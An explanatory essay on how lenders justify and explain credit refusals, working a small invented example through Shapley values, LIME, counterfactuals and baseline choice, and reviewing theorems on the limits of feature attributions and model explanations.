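In August 2026 Górski argued that technical explanations are the wrong approach for consumers because they answer developers' questions. An organisation that gives an applicant weights or formulas satisfies the letter of the law but leaves the applicant no better able to act, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction". Górski says applicants need a justification that sets out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument leading from these to the decision.

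Górski places explanation in the context of discovery and justification in the context of justification, using terms from the philosophy of science and legal theory. Nobody expects a judge to report what happened in their brain during the hearing, and we accept the written judgment as the thing to appeal against. A Polish judge who relies on an expert can't just write that the expert has decided the matter. Górski suggests that a bank that buys a score from an agency, likewise, should not be able to just say that the score decided the matter.

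An applicant told that recent accounts contributed 0.31 to the score has learnt almost nothing. If the lender explains that it treats four new accounts in three months as a sign of financial strain, the applicant can reply that two of them replaced expired cards. Existing guidance already leans towards this kind of justification. The European data protection authorities' list of what to tell people, which Górski quotes, includes why the categories of data are pertinent and why the profile is relevant.

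The reply, which follows Fleisher, is that a justification can hide how a decision was made. An example in Górski illustrates this, although it was meant to describe explanation methods. Górski imagines an applicant who learns that being 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection, and notes that evidence of age discrimination could be useful in court. A lender asked only to justify the same refusal would be unlikely to mention age. It would point to the applicant's modest income and the length of the loan, and cite its lending policy. This might well be persuasive, and the applicant would then spend the appeal arguing about income.

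The comparison with judges is also weaker than it looks, because a lender can test a scoring model directly. It can run a refused application again with a higher income and see whether the refusal stands. We accept that we can't observe a judge's thinking partly because we have no choice, and we compensate with open hearings, a duty to hear both sides and a right of appeal. A judge who writes the reasons also made the decision, while the lender's reasons might come from a clerk or a language model that had no part in the lender's decision.

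Górski proposes having language models draft justifications from the case data and the output of technical explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules expressing what experts know about the system. Górski admits that such models can present false information as fact and that their justifications may only seem convincing. The underlying technical explanation would be the safeguard, which makes it more important than the paper's title suggests.

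Another argument against justification alone is that people care about the procedure as well as the result. Ahn (2026) argues in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* that an opaque procedure makes it hard for the people affected to accept even a correct outcome as legitimate. The paper is conceptual and has no data on whether refused applicants feel this way. But regardless of how they feel, people can't find the mistake in a decision without knowing how it was made.

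The rules mostly require an explanation to describe how the decision was actually made. Regulation B requires lenders to give the factors they actually considered, and the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied. In the Austrian case, a customer who had been refused a phone contract received an explanation that described equal weighting and a very good score. If the Vienna court was right, this explanation was inadequate because it did not describe the assessment that led to the refusal.

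Górski's more moderate formulation, which treats the right to an explanation as covering both technical explanation and legal justification, still holds. The lender's letter should name the factors that pushed the score over the cut-off, show the data behind each of them, and give the lender's reason for counting them, which the applicant will want to dispute.

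## How one credit refusal is explained, with numbers

A lender with a complex model has to explain one score with a few reasons, and it has more freedom in choosing them than most applicants would expect. This example is invented and simple enough to work through by hand. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 0.25. The applicant has a low income (A), a missed payment (B) and a short credit history (C), and the model predicts a risk of 0.34.

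The baseline is an applicant with an ordinary income, no missed payments and a long credit history. The table shows the model's prediction for each combination of the two applicants, with the listed features taken from the refused applicant and the rest from the baseline.

| Features at the applicant's values | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | Accept |
| A | 0.14 | Accept |
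| B | 0.20 | Accept |
| C | 0.12 | Accept |
| A and B | 0.30 | Refuse |
| A and C | 0.16 | Accept |
| B and C | 0.22 | Accept |
| A, B and C | 0.34 | Refuse |

A low income adds 0.04 to the risk of someone with nothing else wrong, but 0.10 to the risk of someone who has missed a payment. The income's contribution therefore has no single value until someone chooses a rule for dividing joint effects between the factors. Traditional scorecards avoid this problem because they award points for each factor separately, so the lender can immediately see which factor lost an applicant the most points.

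### Dividing the risk

The usual rule comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among its players, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on it, with features as the players and the prediction as the winnings. The share of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

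φᵢ is the share and n is the number of features, in this case 3. S is any group of the other features, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of features in it. v(S) is the predicted risk with the features in S at the applicant's values and the rest at the baseline, so the last bracket is the extra risk from adding i to the group. The exclamation marks are factorials (3! = 3 × 2 × 1), and Σ means adding up the results for every S. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both other features, and 1/6 when it contains one of them.

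- Low income: (0.14 − 0.10)/3 + (0.30 − 0.20)/6 + (0.16 − 0.12)/6 + (0.34 − 0.22)/3 = 0.077
- Missed payment: (0.20 − 0.10)/3 + (0.30 − 0.14)/6 + (0.22 − 0.12)/6 + (0.34 − 0.16)/3 = 0.137
- Short history: (0.12 − 0.10)/3 + (0.16 − 0.14)/6 + (0.22 − 0.20)/6 + (0.34 − 0.30)/3 = 0.027

Before rounding, the shares sum to 0.24, the gap between the applicant's risk and the baseline's. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes an equivalent calculation that is easier to picture. It switches the features one at a time, in a random order, from the baseline's values to the applicant's, and records how much the risk rises at each step. A feature's share is the average rise at its step over all possible orders. The missed payment's 0.137 consists of the 0.10 it adds alone, half of the 0.06 that appears only in combination with a low income, and a third of the 0.02 that appears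 only with all three features.

Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive division that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get a share of zero, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination. The proof is a good argument for the formula, but it doesn't justify the table of predictions, which depends on the baseline.

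Dividing a joint effect equally between features can also keep the most useful reasons out of a refusal letter. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, imagine an applicant with a short credit history and heavy use of credit. Together these add 4 points to the score, but either alone adds nothing. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley's rule gives the first two features 2 points each, so a letter with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either reason in the letter. If the credit-use figure were wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

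### A different baseline, a different top reason

If we instead compare the same applicant with people who also missed a payment but have ordinary incomes and long histories, the baseline predicted risk is 0.20. The missed payment (B) gets no share, because the baseline has the same value and switching it changes nothing. Low income gets the average of 0.10 and 0.12, which is 0.11, and short history gets the average of 0.02 and 0.04, which is 0.03. Low income is now the top reason, although the model and the applicant have not changed.

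Both calculations are correct. One explains why this applicant is riskier than someone with a clean record, and the other why they are riskier than someone else who missed a payment. The lender can't choose between the calculations by requiring a baseline applicant it would have approved, since it would have approved both baseline applicants.

The effect is also large in more realistic tests. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed. They chose those 50 either at random or for their similarity to the applicant in the features the model used. Switching between the two methods changed the top reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the model with the true risk formula, which they knew because they had written the simulation,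 changed it for about 7%. Changing the comparison group could therefore alter a bank's refusal letters more than improving its model would.

When one applicant was compared with the random group, a serious late payment contributed 1.87 to a total gap of 1.76, partly offset by other features, and credit-card use contributed −0.07. Against the similar group, the contribution from the late payment fell to 0.61 and that from card use rose to 1.14. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was so big.

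American rules allow more than one comparison. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on refusal notices, a lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people at or slightly above the passing score, or among all applicants. The lender may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results. Shanklin and colleagues note that a 2026 rule removed Regulation B's "effects test" for discrimination but kept the notice requirements. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), which describes a method from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, reports that a common choice in practice is a reference applicant with values at or near the maximum.

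Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference near the approval line, because the letter is supposed to show applicants where they fell short of qualifying, and few of them need to know how they differ from the bank's best customers. That is persuasive, but it causes a problem here. The baseline with the missed payment is closer to the line, at 0.20, and using it would leave the missed payment out of the letter, even though it doubles the risk by itself and lenders have to disclose every principal reason. It seems safer to average over everyone near the line, without selecting people who share the applicant's faults.

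### Where practical tools approximate

Three features need eight predictions. Twenty need 1,048,576, so most tools sample some of the combinations and estimate the rest.

They also usually replace the single baseline with a background sample of real applicants. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that, if the tool fills in missing features directly from that sample, the shares are the average of those obtained by using each applicant in it as the baseline. In the invented case, suppose that some people in the sample have clean records and the others differ only in having missed a payment. Low income then overtakes the missed payment as the top reason once about 35% of the sample has missed one. If the true proportion is close to 35%, two random samples of 100 people can easily produce different top reasons.

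Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much this matters by rerunning SHAP with different background samples of 100 people. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs for the same applicant. On a smaller German credit dataset, the usual top feature stayed on top in about 96–97% of runs. The problem is therefore serious for some models and minor for others, and a lender can find out which kind it has by running the tool several times. (Other researchers have tested how often different methods disagree with each other.)

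Summarising the background with a few typical profiles made the results much steadier. But on the large credit dataset, the top three features then often differed from those found with the full background. The lender would get nearly the same explanation each time, based on a comparison with the typical profiles instead of the full background.

### When features go together

In real data, people with low incomes may also be more likely to have missed a payment. The tool can fill in each missing feature from the baseline, which leaves out this link, or estimate its likely value from the features already known. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using the second method but offered the first as a shortcut.

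The shortcut can produce applicants who could not exist. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of credit-card balance, credit limit and the percentage of the limit in use. Replacing only one of these makes the three figures inconsistent, so Sudjianto and Burakov replace them all together.

Estimating the missing values avoids some impossible combinations but requires knowing how the features vary together. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this relationship is usually unknown, so tools have to approximate it. Estimation can also give a share to a feature that the model never uses. In an example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), such a feature gets as large a share as one the model does use.

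Suppose, for example, that the lender's file also contains a debt collector's flag (D). Everyone who has missed a payment has the flag and nobody else does, but the model does not use it. Suppose also that the tool treats the missed payment as known once it has either B or D, and otherwise works as before. The shares become 0.088 for low income, 0.062 for the missed payment, 0.062 for the flag and 0.028 for short history. Low income is now the top reason, because the tool gives half the credit for the missed payment to a field the model does not use.

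This would be wrong in a refusal letter, since the model never used the flag. An auditor might still find the calculation useful, because a large share for an unused birthplace field would suggest that other inputs carry the same information.

### Which changes would have reversed the refusal

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) defines a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs that would reverse the decision if all of them were changed, but not if only some were. This kind of explanation does not divide the risk among the inputs.

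Starting from the applicant's 0.34, the table gives the answers:

- With an ordinary income, the risk is 0.22, and the lender accepts.
- With no missed payment, the risk is 0.16, and the lender accepts.
- With a long history, the risk is 0.30, and the lender still refuses.

The refusal has two counterfactual explanations, low income and the missed payment. Short history isn't one, even though it has a positive Shapley share. Changing both income and history would also reverse the refusal, but that combination doesn't count because changing income alone is enough.

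Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that explaining a score and explaining a decision are different tasks. Even if Shapley's formula is applied to the decision, counting a refusal as 1 and an acceptance as 0, the applicant cannot learn from the shares whether fixing one problem would be enough. Low income and the missed payment get 0.5 each, and short history gets 0. With the cut-off at 0.25, fixing either the income or the missed payment would be enough. If the cut-off were 0.13, the shares would be the same, but the applicant would have to fix both problems, because either one alone would lead to a refusal.

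In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) checked how often a list of top features would help people reverse a refusal. With a simple model trained on home-equity credit data, 77.3% of the lists from SHAP and 92.7% of those from LIME contained no feature that would reverse the decision if the applicant changed it alone. Even a perfect method would have failed for 59% of those refused, because only 41% could succeed by changing one feature. Another 36.8% had to change several, and the remaining 22.2% could not reverse the decision at all. SHAP's lists contained such a feature for 22.7% of those refused, just over half of the 41% whom a list could have helped.

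Counterfactuals also have weaknesses. "An ordinary income" is the baseline's income, and a smaller rise might have been enough. A full explanation would give the smallest sufficient rise, which means searching between the applicant's income and the baseline's, and the risk may not fall steadily between them. For example, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant using 99% of their available credit whom the model would approve at 66% but not at 55%.

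Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that people often can't change one feature alone. Someone who changes jobs to earn more also resets their length of employment, and the lender may then refuse them for that. The lender also has to decide how much extra income equals another year in a job before it can say which change is smallest.

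Our applicant can act on the advice about income. The counterfactual about paying on time is useful mainly if the record is wrong, since a late payment can't be undone.

### LIME in the same terms

LIME fits its weighted sum to altered copies of the application. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave LIME a setting called the kernel width, which determines how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance from the original.

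There are only eight possible copies. If they all count equally, the fitted weights are 0.075 for low income, 0.135 for the missed payment and 0.025 for short history, very close to the Shapley shares. If each changed feature makes a copy count a quarter as much, the weights are 0.101, 0.161 and 0.033. This second fit estimates the applicant's own risk well (0.336, compared with the model's 0.34) but the baseline poorly (0.041 instead of 0.10). If the lender keeps lowering the fraction below a quarter, the weights approach 0.12, 0.18 and 0.04, the drops in risk from changing each feature alone.

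Lundberg and Lee showed that one weighting of the copies makes this kind of fit reproduce the Shapley values exactly. With three features, it forces the sum to be right for both the applicant and the baseline, and gives equal weight to the six mixtures in between. Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, uses this weighting.

The reasons come in the same order at every width here, partly by luck. With a more irregular model, a different width can change which features matter. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is very irregular even close to the applicant, there may be no faithful weighted sum. They suggest measuring how well the sum matches the model on the copies and showing the result to the user. A lender that uses LIME should do this, because the weights look equally precise whether the fit is good or bad.

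### Importance across all applicants

Managers often see a global explanation as a feature importance chart, which ranks the model's features. One common version averages the size of each feature's Shapley shares over a group of applicants. Suppose that of 100 applicants, 55 have none of the three problems, 35 have only a low income, 5 have only a missed payment, and 5 have all three. Low income then averages 0.018, the missed payment 0.012 and short history 0.001. Low income tops the chart because it is common, but the missed payment is still the main reason for our applicant's refusal.

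The lender therefore shouldn't copy the reasons in its letters from the chart. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, late payments had on average twice as large a share as card use among refused applicants, but card use was the top reason for 26% of them.

Another version retrains the model without a feature and measures how much worse it performs. This can mislead in the opposite direction when two features carry the same information. Removing either the missed payment or the debt collector's flag would barely affect performance, because the retrained model would use the other instead, and a manager might conclude that late payment hardly matters.

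### The cut-off

Suppose that when the managers tightened the cut-off in January, they lowered it from 0.35 to 0.25. The applicant's risk of 0.34 would have been acceptable in December, but none of the explanation methods shows that the cut-off changed. The Shapley shares, the LIME weights and the importance chart are the same for both months because they describe the model, which didn't change. The counterfactuals depend on the cut-off but take it as fixed, so they only list things the applicant might have done differently.

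The calculation can include the cut-off, with its move from 0.35 to 0.25 treated as a fourth feature and Shapley's formula applied to the decision. The lender refuses only if a low income, a missed payment and the new cut-off are all present, so each gets a third. By this measure, the managers' decision in January contributed as much to the refusal as the missed payment did.

If the applicant raises their income until the model predicts 0.22, but the managers have meanwhile lowered the cut-off to 0.20, the lender will refuse them again. According to Barocas and colleagues, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the change gets the loan even if the model is different by then. Lenders would find an open-ended promise hard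 to accept, since it might bind them through a recession. A promise with an expiry date seems more practical, and would tell applicants how long they have to make the change.

### What an auditor needs to reproduce the explanation

An auditor who receives only the letter and the model can't check the letter's reasons, because several quite different letters could fit the same model. The lender therefore has to record the choices it made.

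| What to record | In the invented case | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | The record the model received that day | A later, corrected record would give different shares |
| Model version and scale | Risk as a probability | Some methods divide log-odds instead (here the order would be the same) |
| Baseline | Ordinary income, no missed payment, long history | Another baseline makes low income the top reason |
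| Linked features | Each feature filled in separately | Estimating missing values can give an unused field a share |
| Tool settings | All eight combinations, no sampling | Sample size, random seeds and LIME's kernel width affect the result |
| Counterfactual search | One feature at a time, set to the baseline's value | Other limits would produce other advice |
| Rule for choosing reasons | Largest positive shares first | Decides whether short history appears in the letter |
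| Cut-off | 0.25 since January, previously 0.35 | The applicant would have passed in December |
| Who or what refused | The score; the reviewer changed nothing | The source of the reasons depends on this |

The last row follows from the CFPB commentary. If the score led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors scored. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and a person then refused the application, the reasons must come from what that person reviewed, and they cannot be calculated from the model.

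A random seed is a number that determines a program's random choices. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) advises anyone who wants to reproduce a training run to record the seed for each source of randomness separately, along with the software and hardware settings. Hwang and colleagues found that the seed for Kernel SHAP's choice of feature combinations had no effect when the tool sampled them, so it is safer to save the background sample itself and the resulting shares. Better still, the lender can group its fields into the dozen or so factors that a letter might mention. Twelve factors have only 4,096 combinations for each baseline, so the lender can calculate the shares exactly and the auditor can repeat the calculation without a seed.

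## What has been proved about the limits of explanations

Testing an explanation method shows how it performed on the models tested, while a theorem can show that no method of a given type, including future ones, can do a certain job under stated assumptions. An auditor who knows the theorem can stop asking for the impossible and be suspicious of a vendor who claims to have achieved it. But a theorem applies only where its assumptions hold, and most of the theorems below concern the worst case, so they prove that a method can fail but not how often it does.

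Several of the proofs rely on finding two systems that give the auditor identical evidence but need opposite verdicts. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) gives a simple example in which a safe system and a harmful one leave exactly the same records before deployment. However carefully the auditor reads those records, any rule applied to them will approve both systems equally often and reject both equally often. If the rule abstains 20% of the time, approvals and rejections make up the other 80%, so one of them happens at least 40% of the time. The auditor therefore either approves the harmful system at least 40% of the time or rejects the safe one at least that often.

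### One attribution, two opposite models

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, use this trick against SHAP and similar methods. Their result covers every feature attribution that has two properties:

- Completeness: the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output for the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the share it would get if its own function were the whole model.

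SHAP has both, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a path from the baseline to the case.

For example, two invented models predict default from income alone. The applicant earns €30,000, and the baseline is somebody who earns €60,000.

| Income | Risk in model 1 | Risk in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| €28,000 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| €30,000 (applicant) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
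| €32,000 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| €60,000 (baseline) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When income is the only feature, completeness determines its share, which is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 in both models. Yet a raise of €2,000 would lower the applicant's risk in model 1 and increase it in model 2, and someone who sees only the 0.20 can't tell which would happen. A share of zero can also mislead. If model 1 gave the baseline a risk of 0.30 as well, income's share would be zero, although small changes in the applicant's income would still change the model's output.

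The example also works with many features. If both models ignore everything except income, linearity gives income the same share as before. Flexible models do behave like Model 2 in places, as Cheon and colleagues found with one applicant's credit use.

The theorem is about any rule that looks only at the attribution and answers a yes/no question about the model's behaviour near the applicant, such as whether a higher income raises the risk. Sensitivity is the rule's lowest chance of answering "yes" among all the models where that is right, and specificity is its lowest chance of answering "no" among all those where that is right. Then:

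sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives the right answer with probability 0.5 for each of the two invented models, for a total of 1. No rule can exceed that total, because it must answer "yes" with the same probability, p, for both models, so it is right with probability p for one and 1 − p for the other.

The result requires a flexible class of models, such as ordinary neural networks, and a baseline that includes some cases outside the neighbourhood in question. It also requires inputs that can take more than a few values, so it does not apply to the worked example with eight predictions, where each feature had only two values.

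"No better than guessing" describes what can be guaranteed across all such models, but a lender has only one, and attributions may be more accurate for that model. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this by looking at averages. They take simple models of the form axⁿ − x, draw a at random from a bell curve, and compare the sign of the attribution at x = 1 with the sign of the slope there. Suppose n is 2, and x averages 0 and x² averages 0.6 in the baseline. The attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so the signs disagree when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. In their tests on real datasets, including one about credit approval, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case.

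### Questions that escape, and testing the model directly

If the model is linear, its slope is the same everywhere, and anyone who knows the baseline can calculate the slope from the share. In any smooth model, the slope at the applicant's own values correctly describes the effect of very small changes to those values. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear methods can fail even for these small changes, because those methods also depend on how the model behaves at the baseline, far from the applicant's values.

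The theorem also doesn't apply to the question of why this applicant scored worse than the baseline. Completeness is designed for that question, which is close to the one a lender has to answer in an American refusal notice. The lender can still use SHAP to pick reasons for its letter, provided nobody takes "income: 0.20" to mean that earning slightly more would help.

Someone who wants to know whether earning slightly more would help can rerun the model with a higher income. Suppose the predicted risk can't change by more than 0.01 for each €1,000 of income. If the lender reruns the application at every €1,000 step, the risk between two steps can differ from the nearest result by at most 0.005. Boosted trees, which are common in credit scoring, have no such limit because their predictions change in jumps, but anyone who can read the trees can list where the jumps are.

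Testing takes many more runs when several inputs may change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that checking whether small changes in ten inputs would noticeably change a model's output takes roughly 20,000 runs, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. The test never wrongly reports that a model is sensitive, and it detects a sensitive model more than 90% of the time. Running a credit model 20,000 times is easy, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The auditor also has to decide which question to test, a decision people can avoid when they use an attribution chart.

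*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a check in the proof language Lean, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when some features carry the same information. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. For example, two training runs could give the lender equally accurate models, one relying mainly on missed payments and the other on the debt collector's flag. A ranking that is faithful to each model changes between runs, and one that stays the same is wrong about one of them. With faithful rankings, a lender that retrains its model every quarter would change the reasons in its letters without any cause an applicant could understand. Allowing ties avoids this, for instance by reporting both fields as "payment record".

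### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit on explanations of any form, for any kind of AI system. They show that the following four conditions can't all hold:

- The environment is complex. The measure is the length of the shortest program that turns an input x into the right output y, averaged over cases. This length is called the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, C(y|x).
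- The system performs well, meaning that it gives the right outputs a high probability, Q(y|x).
- The explanation is interpretable. Suzuki and Wang require only that it is short, since nobody can interpret a text too long to read.
- The explanation is completely faithful. From it, a computer following a fixed rule can work out the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes.

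The argument is easiest to follow with the language model that drafts the lender's letters.

1. Suppose the lender has a short, completely faithful explanation of how the language model responds to one applicant's file. A computer can then calculate how likely the model is to write any given letter.
2. With those probabilities, the computer can build a code that gives likely letters short code words. The code word for letter y takes about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits, so it is short if the model performs well.
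3. Given the file, the explanation and the code word are together enough to reconstruct the letter.
4. They therefore amount to a program that produces the letter, and can't be much shorter than the shortest such program.

In symbols:

−log₂ Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, and L is the most bits that any character needs. The logarithm of L|e| is the small number of bits needed to mark where the explanation ends, and c is a constant that is the same for every system and case. If the right letters are complex and the model is good at producing them, the explanation must be long to make up the difference.

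The explanation the inequality requires may be short. Suppose the shortest program for a 2,000-character letter takes 5,000 bits, and the model's code word takes 1,000. Ignoring the constant and the logarithm, the explanation needs at least 4,000 bits, or about 570 characters of plain English text, which anyone could read. In general, C(y|x) can't be much greater than the length of the letter, because a program can contain the letter itself. For a decision to accept or refuse, which takes one bit, the inequality rules out practically nothing.

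It has more force for a global explanation, since all the letters the lender sends in a year can be treated as a single very long output. Whether the explanation must then be unreadable depends on the letters' Kolmogorov complexity, which no general procedure can calculate. Suzuki and Wang instead hypothesize that, since computers couldn't write good text until large language models arrived, probably no short program can do it.

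They also estimate that a person reading day and night would take 14 years to read all the parameters of a small language model. The model has seven billion parameters at eight bits each, or 56 billion bits, and a person can read about 4 billion bits a year. These figures don't show that every completely faithful explanation must be as long, because the parameters are only one such explanation.

### Choosing which condition to give up

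| Condition to give up | What the lender could do | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Complex environment | Assemble letters from a fixed set of paragraphs | Letters that suit unusual cases |
| Good performance | Use a model simple enough to describe in full | Some accuracy, perhaps very little |
| Interpretable explanation | Give the auditor all the code and parameters | Applicants get nothing they can read |
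| Complete faithfulness | Explain only the behaviour that matters to the decision | Any guarantee about the rest |

An auditor might be satisfied with the code and parameters, since a computer can use them to rerun any decision without anyone reading them. For most purposes, though, Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness. They conclude that AI governance should assume explanations will never be completely faithful.

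That is good advice as long as nobody takes it as permission to give false reasons. An explanation can be incomplete and still be true. "With no missed payment, the predicted risk would have been 0.16, and we would have accepted you" leaves out nearly everything about the model, but anyone who can run the model can check whether the statement is true. The theorem does not prevent a company from describing the procedure it "actually applied", as the EU's Court of Justice requires.

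### Would a bounded error be enough?

Complete faithfulness is an extreme requirement, because a single wrong probability violates it. Suzuki and Wang leave explanations with limited error to future work. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model, and studies how long it must be for a given error. An explanation with no error must be as long as the shortest program for the model. Any explanation much simpler than that must differ from the model on at least one input.

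A wrong explanation for one input out of many millions might never matter to anybody, but a low average error can still leave many people with wrong explanations. If explanations are wrong for 2% of 50,000 refused applicants, 1,000 people get a wrong one.

A limit on the worst case is much more useful. If the explanation's predicted risk is always within 0.02 of the model's and the cut-off is 0.25, the two agree on the decision for everyone the model puts above 0.27 or below 0.23. The refused applicant, at 0.34, is well above 0.27, and the lender can rerun the model for people between 0.23 and 0.27.

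Keeping an explanation's error within a set limit can require a very long explanation. Rao considers describing a smooth model with a table, made by dividing the range of each input into equal steps and recording one output for each combination. With ten steps per input, three inputs need 1,000 entries and twenty need 10²⁰. Halving the error means doubling the steps, which multiplies the size of the table by 8 for three inputs and by about a million for twenty. Some smooth models need descriptions on that scale, although a scorecard with twenty inputs fits on a page. Rao also shows that explanations can be much simpler if they only have to hold near one applicant.

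Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret and negligible error. A regulator who accepts this could still ask for explanations with a stated error over a stated region of inputs, which would be a more useful requirement.

An explanation can match a model's outputs almost exactly and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well even though the model never used race. An auditor would therefore need both a limit on the explanation's error and a test of whether changing the factors it names changes the model's output.

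### What an outsider can check

Someone also has to measure the error, which is hard without access to the model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies the case where an auditor, or a group of applicants pooling their letters, sees only decisions and explanations. Each explanation is a simple rule that should hold in some region around the applicant, and the auditor checks it against other people in that region.

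The number of cases an auditor needs to check an explanation provably grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of people in the region the explanation covers. If one applicant in 100,000 falls in that region, a file of 50,000 will probably contain nobody to check the explanation against. Regions also shrink fast as the number of inputs grows. In an artificial example with d inputs, an explanation that draws a straight boundary is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With 20 inputs, that limit is less than one case in a billion.

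The proof doesn't cover Shapley methods, which don't specify the region where an explanation applies. It also assumes that the auditor must wait for real applicants. An auditor who can run the model can invent as many similar applicants as the test requires, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg themselves argue for giving auditors more access. Explanations may even speed up an audit when the auditor can choose the queries. *XAudit* (2022) found that explanations considerably reduced the average number of queries needed, though the number remained high in the worst cases and the paper left incorrect explanations to later work.

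Some facts are missing from the model altogether. A model is calibrated if, for example, 34% of the people it gives a 34% risk of default do default. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that nobody can reliably estimate calibration from a model's outputs without knowing what happened afterwards. The lender is in this position with everyone it refuses, because it never learns whether they would have repaid. If its predictions for them could be either right or 0.2 too high, any estimate of the error must be off by at least 0.1 in one of the two cases. Asking a language model to judge the predictions doesn't help, because it has only the same outputs and no record of repayments.

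### Using a model people can read

Rudin draws a more radical conclusion from the same problem, that organisations should use models people can read directly for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched the model completely would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell when. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) repeats the argument and casts doubt on whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box.

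According to Rudin, the usual objection that readable models must be less accurate is a myth, at least for structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning). A well-known chart of the supposed trade-off between readability and accuracy, from the American defence research agency DARPA, had no numbers on its axes and was not based on data.

Rudin's evidence comes partly from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved performance significantly. The team's most accurate final models were simple.

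The other main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict rearrest. It needs more than 130 inputs, but a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, was equally accurate. Having so many inputs also makes errors likely. If people mistype 1% of the entries, nearly three forms in four will contain a mistake.

This is good evidence that organisations shouldn't assume a trade-off, but it doesn't rule one out in a particular case. Matching COMPAS's accuracy means little if COMPAS was inaccurate. A difference of 1% may also matter. If it meant one percentage point of accuracy, a lender with 100,000 applicants would get 1,000 more decisions wrong. The lender can check by training both kinds of model on its own data and comparing them on later loans, and it seems fair to ask whoever prefers the black box to show its advantage. The vendor may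 be reluctant, since, as Rudin points out, it is hard to charge for each prediction when the customer could work it out from three rules.

A readable model avoids many of the limits these theorems prove. It is its own completely faithful explanation, and if it is linear, an attribution gives its slope correctly. In Suzuki and Wang's terms, Rudin is betting that predicting default from a table of figures is simple enough for a short model to do well. But the lender still has to choose a baseline when it gives reasons for a decision, and an auditor can't tell from even a perfectly readable scorecard that the credit bureau's feed was out of date.

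The argument is much weaker for text and images. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but maintains that designers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. Nobody has a three-rule model that can write a letter or answer a customer's questions about a loan. The lender can limit the problem by using a readable scorecard for both the decision and the reasons, and fixed paragraphs for the letter. That stops working once the lender uses a language model to judge from bank statements whether an applicant's income is reliable, because the language model is then part of the decision.

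## Experiments on the reliability of explanation methods

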